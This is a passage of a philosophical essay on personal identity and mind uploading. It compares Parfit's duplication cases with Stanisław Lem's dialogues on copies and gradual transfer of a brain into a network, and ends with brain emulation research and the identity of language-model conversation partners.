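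Parfit's reason goes back to "Personal Identity" (1971) and to an operation he took from the British philosopher David Wiggins. Suppose surgeons transplant one half of my brain into a new body and destroy the other half. I would survive, since people do live on with half a brain. Now suppose they transplant both halves, each into a different body. Each of the two people is related to me just as the single survivor was. They cannot both be me, because they are two different people, and nothing favours one over the other, so I am neither. Yet it would be strange to call this as bad as death, when the only difference is that both halves survived. So identity cannot be what matters in survival. Parfit thinks what matters is psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits. He thinks the chain can have any cause, including a radio signal.

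Lem had performed the same operation on Smith and could have derived a problem from it. If each half alone would be Smith, and if nobody else's existence can make a difference (the premise behind the two scanners), then both halves are Smith, although they are two people. To avoid this contradiction, Parfit keeps the logic of identity but denies that identity is important.

### Two verdicts on one offer

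Philonous's offer to build the second Hylas before the execution creates nearly the same situation as the branch line. A man will soon die, and another man with his memories and intentions already exists and will outlive him. Hylas and Parfit agree that the other man is not Hylas, but they disagree about how much that should trouble him. In the *Summa*, Lem imagines a bank that stores everybody's atomic plan, so that a family can replace a relative who has died in an accident. He sees nothing immoral in this, but he denies that the plan gives anyone an "existential reserve", whereas for Parfit it gives something very close to one.

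Hylas can reply that he is afraid of losing experiences, and that the copy's experiences are no use to him. The man on Earth will not taste the replica's breakfast on Mars, and if his last hours are painful, the pain will still be his despite good news from Mars. Parfit's verdict is also hard to accept in the hammer case. If a replica is about as good as survival, the operator who kills Smith after a successful scan takes very little from him. In *The Tale Parfit Tells*, Read (2015) uses Christopher Priest's novel *The Prestige* and the Nolan brothers' film of it to dispute both Parfit's method and his moral. In the film, a stage magician duplicates himself night after night, and each time one of the two men drowns in a tank under the stage.

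Parfit can ask what exactly Hylas would be missing, since both of them have given up the soul and all the memories, wishes and plans will go on. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, says that most of us hold strong beliefs about what our own identity involves, even if we are not aware of them. He would attribute Hylas's horror to such a belief. Philonous gave the same diagnosis when Hylas wanted his copy asleep in the same bed.

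Lem and Parfit both think that a few days of overlap can't matter much, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Lem starts from the branch line, where the traveller obviously dies, and infers that he dies in the simple case as well. Parfit starts from the simple case, which he finds about as good as survival, and infers that the branch line cannot be much worse. The divided-brain case supports Parfit only in part, because each of the two people in it has half of the original living brain, while the man on Mars has none of the traveller's. Someone could therefore agree that identity is not what matters and still refuse to be telegraphed, because they think that what matters is the survival of the brain. Parfit answers that a blind man given artificial eyes would not complain about their unusual way of producing sight if they gave him the same visual experiences as real ones. This is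 persuasive about seeing, but the blind man is still there after the operation to enjoy the result, and Lem and Parfit disagree about whether the traveller is still there after he is telegraphed.

### What Lem anticipated

Lem described Parfit's cases before Parfit did, but he did not reach Parfit's conclusion. He published the case of a copy made before its original's death in 1957. The harmless scanner and the two half-brains in separate bodies followed in 1964, three years before Wiggins published his version of the half-brain case. Lem came near Parfit's conclusion a few pages before the telegraph case, where he compares two men. One is Smith, a former bank clerk who has lived on without a break but now climbs mountains and lectures at Oxford. The other is an impostor whom a "devious cyberneticist" has made into a perfect likeness of Smith as he used to be. The first man is Smith if the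 test is continuity, and the second is Smith if the test is an unchanged personality. Lem concludes that once such changes are possible, identity becomes a matter of definition rather than investigation. He never reconciled this with his certainty that the telegraphed man is dead.

Nothing suggests that Parfit borrowed from Lem. *Summa Technologiae* appeared in English only in 2013, and *Dialogues* later still. The encyclopedia article *Teletransportation paradox* mentions that *The Mind's I*, a 1981 anthology, is in Parfit's bibliography. That book reprints three pieces by Lem, but none is about a telegraphed man, and Parfit had published his argument from the divided brain ten years before the anthology appeared.

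The British philosopher Bernard Williams also raised the problem of duplication, in a paper published in the 1956–57 proceedings of the Aristotelian Society. He imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes. If this could happen to Charles, it could also happen to his brother Robert. They cannot both be Fawkes, so Williams held that Charles is only very like Fawkes, even if it happens to him alone. The case resembles Lem's crowd of Hylases, but with only two men and no machine. Lem had finished his book by 1956, so he and Williams almost certainly did not know of each other's work.

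Lucretius's reassembled atoms are a much older precedent. He held that things grow only from their own seeds, so atoms could not, in Okołowski's example, suddenly come together as Lucretius on the 867th day of his life. A repeated Lucretius would have to begin at conception and would then lead his own life. Lem allows more to chance in Dialogue III, where Hylas looks at the stars and hopes that his atoms will one day come together again. Philonous says that a motor car, complete with pistons and wiring, is more likely to form by accident in a bed of iron ore. He grants that in unlimited time another Hylas might appear, and may already be strolling through a distant nebula. But that Hylas would have no memory of this one and no causal tie to him, and only he would enjoy the walk.

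## Moving a mind step by step into an electrical network

After arguing that nobody can rebuild the dead, Philonous suggests to Hylas that surgeons could connect a living brain to an artificial network, let the network gradually take over the brain's work, and finally disconnect the brain. He denies that this would be a resurrection, because the person would never stop existing and would only move to a more durable material. But Lem first has to show that a mind could exist in such a material, which takes him most of Dialogues IV and V.

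### A brain made of iron

Hylas believes that only living things can be conscious. Philonous replies that Hylas himself could not think for a second without the iron in his respiratory enzymes. Hylas fairly objects that this iron is part of a living system. Philonous argues better when he classifies devices by what they do, putting the heart with pumps, the kidney with filters and the nervous system with networks that have feedback. Surgeons already had mechanical substitutes for the heart and kidney. Our bodies consist of watery proteins only because life began in a warm sea, out of whatever was dissolved there. An engineer can choose from more materials, so a brain made of iron could think, as long as it worked in the same way as a living one.

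Hylas suspects that consciousness would be missing. Philonous answers that "consciousness" is a collective name for seeing, remembering, thinking and feeling, and that there is nothing more to it. He also explains why feelings are private. Only Hylas feels his hunger because the nerves from his stomach lead only to his brain. If a surgeon connected them to Philonous's brain, Philonous would feel hungry whenever Hylas's stomach was empty.

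In Dialogue V, Lem holds that consciousness requires internal feedback as well as the kind that guides a homing torpedo. The torpedo corrects its course but learns nothing. An anti-aircraft system with a memory can learn from its misses, but it has no thoughts about its own state. A network with internal feedback circulates signals about its own signals. It can sum up a whole internal state in a symbol, such as "sadness", and call that state up again. Its personality is the set of priorities that determines which impulses pass first, like the right of way at a crossroads. The network's entire history has shaped these priorities.

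Consciousness is thus a process that runs through the whole network. Owczarek illustrates this with a thought experiment from *Summa Technologiae*, in which engineers scatter the blocks of a thinking machine all over the Earth. The separate blocks are dead, but when connected they form one personality, which is in no particular place.

Philonous defines consciousness as a feature of a system that you can know if and only if you are that system. Because this definition would also cover the nerve knots of an insect, he adds that the system must be about as complex as a human brain.

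Much of this anticipates *functionalism*, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Karlsen and Granberg (2021), in *Functionalism and Personal Identity*, explain that a functionalist defines pain, for example, by its causal relations to sensory input, behaviour and other mental states. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the view in the 1960s, after Lem's book. But by Lem's definition, only the network itself could know that it was in pain. Functionalism does not need this condition, since a functionalist who had traced every cause and effect in the network could tell from outside. Hylas sees that, by Lem's definition, a machine might talk and behave exactly like a person, and the only way to find out whether it was conscious would be to become the machine.

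Philonous promises to show Hylas how to become a machine. The transfer in Dialogue VI is therefore also a test of whether the inner quality of experience disappears along the way. The test is weak because a network that does everything the brain did will report that nothing has changed, whether or not the experience has survived.

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers later examined a similar case, in which silicon chips replace the neurons of a brain one by one. Karlsen and Granberg describe three possible outcomes: the person's experience might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or stay the same. Chalmers rules out a sudden loss, since replacing a single neuron is unlikely to end experience, but philosophers still dispute the other two outcomes. Majewski thinks the conversations between Hylas and Philonous show how attempts to define consciousness fail. Philonous eventually leaves open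 whether a network has inner experience, saying that cybernetics does not deal with the question.

Even if Lem's theory is right, it only concerns whether a network is conscious. An atomic copy of Hylas would be conscious too, but Hylas could still be dead.

### The operation

Philonous begins with two people whose peripheral nerves are joined by surgeons, so that one can see through the other's eyes. The surgeons then lay a ladder of living or artificial fibres between the two brains. The immediate result would be chaos, because an impulse means something only within the network that produced it. But Philonous expects the brains to learn to work together, much as a patient who has lost the feeling in his muscles cannot walk at first, then learns to do it by watching his legs.

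In time, the two people would become one consciousness with two bodies, and neither original person would remain. So nobody can enter another mind as an observer, only as part of a new mind. Cutting the ladder between their brains would not restore the two people, because both brains would have changed.

This raises a difficulty for the main operation, which also connects a brain to a second network. If Hylas would not survive a union with Philonous, why should he survive one with a machine? The answer seems to be that Lem makes the machine blank. It has no memories or priorities of its own, so there is nobody in it for Hylas to merge with. The procedure then runs as follows:

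1. Engineers build a network of about ten billion working elements, which is Lem's figure for the nerve cells in a brain.
2. Surgeons attach it section by section, because attaching it all at once might cause something like a short circuit. The living brain starts to use each new section and gradually absorbs it into its own activity.
3. Once the network carries out most of the mental processes, the surgeons cut off the brain in small portions. Each time, they wait until the network has taken over the work of the portion they are about to disconnect.
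4. In the end the network does everything, and it holds the memories, the priorities and the internal feedback that made up the personality.

The body must be given up too, since it would wear out. Hylas rejects eternal life as a thinking iron box. Philonous replies that he is only describing what may be possible within a thousand years, and that people may feel differently by then. He admits it is far off. The largest network that engineers of the 1950s could have built would have had about 10,000 elements, and a machine equal to the brain would have used about 100 million watts, while the brain uses less than a hundred.

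Philonous calls this transfer the only immortality open to people, because mental processes such as sorrow cannot exist apart from the network that carries them out. A rebuilt body would belong to someone else and the old one is mortal, so the only option left is to move the process while it is running. Hylas asks whether it could move to a young living brain instead. Philonous thinks this would be more difficult, because a mature but empty brain is hard to find and an old man's memories would nearly fill it from the start. Even the electrical network could not make anyone strictly immortal, because an unlimited life would need an unlimited memory.

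### Mr. Jones in court

Hylas also asks how anyone could check that the personality had remained unchanged. Philonous talks about painless surgery and smaller components but never offers a test. Lem had already made a comedy out of this problem in a 1955 short story, published in English as "Are you there, Mr. Jones?".

Harry Jones is a racing driver who has had so many accidents that the Cybernetics Company has replaced every part of him, including his brain. He cannot pay, so the company sues to get its property back. It had lost an earlier case, when half of his brain was still his own and taking back the parts would have killed him. Now it argues that Jones no longer exists, while also accusing him of fraud. Jones answers that a heap of machinery cannot defraud anybody, and that if he is a person, the company cannot own him. The baffled judge adjourns the trial after Jones's brother,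 who has come to vouch for him, turns out to be a robot too.

In Karlsen and Granberg's reading, the plot relies on an early form of functionalism, because each new part does the job of an old one, though badly. Jones's "Genius" brain hums all night and has given him a compulsion to count railings and cats. He may be turning into someone else. Karlsen and Granberg also wonder whether his memories come from his old brain, since the company replaced each half in a single operation.

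The procedure in Dialogue VI should prevent such a break, because each section of the network works alongside living tissue before that tissue is replaced. But Philonous does not explain how memories the brain isn't using would reach the network. He has told Hylas that people can normally recall less than a millionth of what their memory holds. A network that learned by taking part in the brain's activity might never acquire the rest.

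### A hundred days or one second

Philonous defends the transfer by comparing it to metabolism, though here the new material is of a different kind. He argues that the change from protein to metal seems like a leap only to someone who ignores the stages between the beginning and the end.

Writers on *uploading*, the proposed transfer of a mind to a computer, distinguish destructive scanning, harmless scanning and gradual replacement. According to Dzida and colleagues, Grabarczyk classes Lem's procedure as gradual replacement, which he considers the only one of the three that would preserve personal identity. His condition is that consciousness keeps working without interruption and does not split into two independent systems even for a moment.

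But if Hylas could survive being frozen and thawed, as both friends agreed in Dialogue I, uninterrupted operation cannot be essential. That leaves the requirement that two systems never exist at once, and the fact that each stage grows out of the one before.

According to Dzida and colleagues, Chalmers thinks the difference between gradual and destructive uploading is one of speed. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Hylas's brain each day for 100 days. If he survives this, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive at 1% an hour, or 1% a minute. If they keep speeding up, the surgeons eventually replace the whole brain within one second, which looks very much like destroying it and putting a copy in the same skull. Philonous ridiculed Hylas for hoping to survive something similar in his sleep. So either the copy is Hylas, or the gradual procedure also kills him.

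A defender of Lem can reply that the parts need time to work together. In Dialogue VII, Lem puts the delay in a nervous system's response at about a tenth of a second. If the surgeons replace 100 portions in one second, they will have replaced ten before the brain can respond to the loss of the first, and little of the new material will ever have cooperated with the old. Lem's network also starts out blank and acquires its functions from the living brain, whereas each of Chalmers's chips is a finished substitute for its neuron from the start, so rushing Lem's procedure would leave the surgeons with an empty machine.

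This makes the slow transfer a different process from copying, but it does not prove that the difference keeps Hylas alive. Proving that would require an account of causal descent, which Lem never gave.

Even if no single step kills Hylas, the whole operation might, just as a man can go bald by losing one hair at a time although no single loss makes him bald. According to Owczarek, Lem applied this puzzle to the opposite process in the *Summa*, where an engineer keeps improving a machine and nobody can say at which point it becomes conscious.

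### Copying the finished network

Suppose the transfer has worked and Hylas is living in the network. Technicians now record all its settings and build two more networks just like it, which brings back the problem of the crowd of Hylases. Philonous can say that only the first network is Hylas, because only that one took over from his brain. But then a backup is useless to Hylas, because if the first network burns out and the technicians restore it from their record, he is dead and a stranger has his memories. Hylas can replace worn parts one at a time for as long as he likes, but he can't survive a complete breakdown.

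The surgeons could produce a second Hylas without copying anything. Philonous says they only cut the brain's connections, without destroying the brain itself, so someone could keep the severed portions alive and rejoin them. The result would be a network that had taken over from Hylas without a break, and a brain made of his own cells that remembered being him. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described a similar case in the seventeenth century, in which a man saves the old planks of a ship under repair and builds another ship from them.

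Most people would probably say that Hylas had woken up in his old brain if the network had failed in the meantime, but they may say that he is in the network if it is still running. Whether the man with the old brain is Hylas then depends on a machine in another room, and Philonous rejected that kind of dependence in the story of the traveller who came home from Sirius. Parfit could accept this result because he thought identity is not what matters, but Lem needed identity because he was offering Hylas more than a successor.

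### Lem's retreat

In the essay he added to the second edition, Lem admitted that the engineering had not gone as he expected. Components had shrunk enough to close the gap in size and efficiency between brain and machine, yet nobody was close to building a substitute for a brain. He now thought the real difficulty was programming one. He had also assumed that much of the brain's structure was superfluous, but hardly any of it was. Still, he knew of no law of nature that ruled out the project, and he expected people to succeed eventually.

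In Owczarek's reading of the *Summa*, Lem by then seems to reject transferring an old personality into a new, artificial one, since this would only look like a continuation and would be closer to murder. Her main example is an operation that rebuilds Smith's brain until he has Napoleon's character. Lem concludes that this would kill Smith, but he also says that no clear line separates such a killing from a change that the person survives.

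The example undermines Philonous's confidence in small steps, since Smith too could become Napoleon one step at a time. It does not quite refute Dialogue VI, because the surgeons there change the material and try to preserve the character.

According to Owczarek, Lem rejected the artificial brain outright in his 1996 essays and ruled out connecting other systems to a living brain. He doubted that a chip in one place could do much, because mental processes are spread throughout the brain. He still considered biochips that might take over from damaged neurons. This exception is surprising because a gradual transfer would begin by replacing a few neurons.

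### Brain emulation and digital copies today

Researchers who try to reproduce brains in computers have so far taken the approach of Dialogue I, recording a structure and rebuilding it, rather than that of Dialogue VI. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, reviews how researchers record the activity of neurons, map their connections, and build working models from the results. When the report was published, nobody had fully emulated any animal's brain, not even the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*.

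Brain simulation has gone furthest with the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of more than 125,000 of its neurons, based on a map of their connections. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to neurons that control feeding. The simulation has about ten times as many elements as Philonous thought anyone could build, but its neurons are much simpler than real ones. The method is also destructive, because the map came from thin slices of a dead fly's brain, and no one supposes that the fly survived as the simulation.

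Philosophers have found a new case of duplication in AI chatbots, because a company can run one language model in many conversations at once. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), the British philosopher Jonathan Birch warns that users have an illusion of talking to one lasting partner, when computers in different places may be producing successive replies. He considers two speculative ways consciousness could still exist in such a system. It might flicker briefly with each piece of processing, creating a great many subjects, or a single subject might lie behind all the characters the model plays.

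Chalmers asks in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025) what the user's conversation partner is. He favors something tied to the particular conversation over the whole model or the hardware, so one model would have many such partners. Whether any of them is conscious is a separate question. But if one were, it could routinely be duplicated, since a user can copy a conversation halfway through and continue it in two directions.
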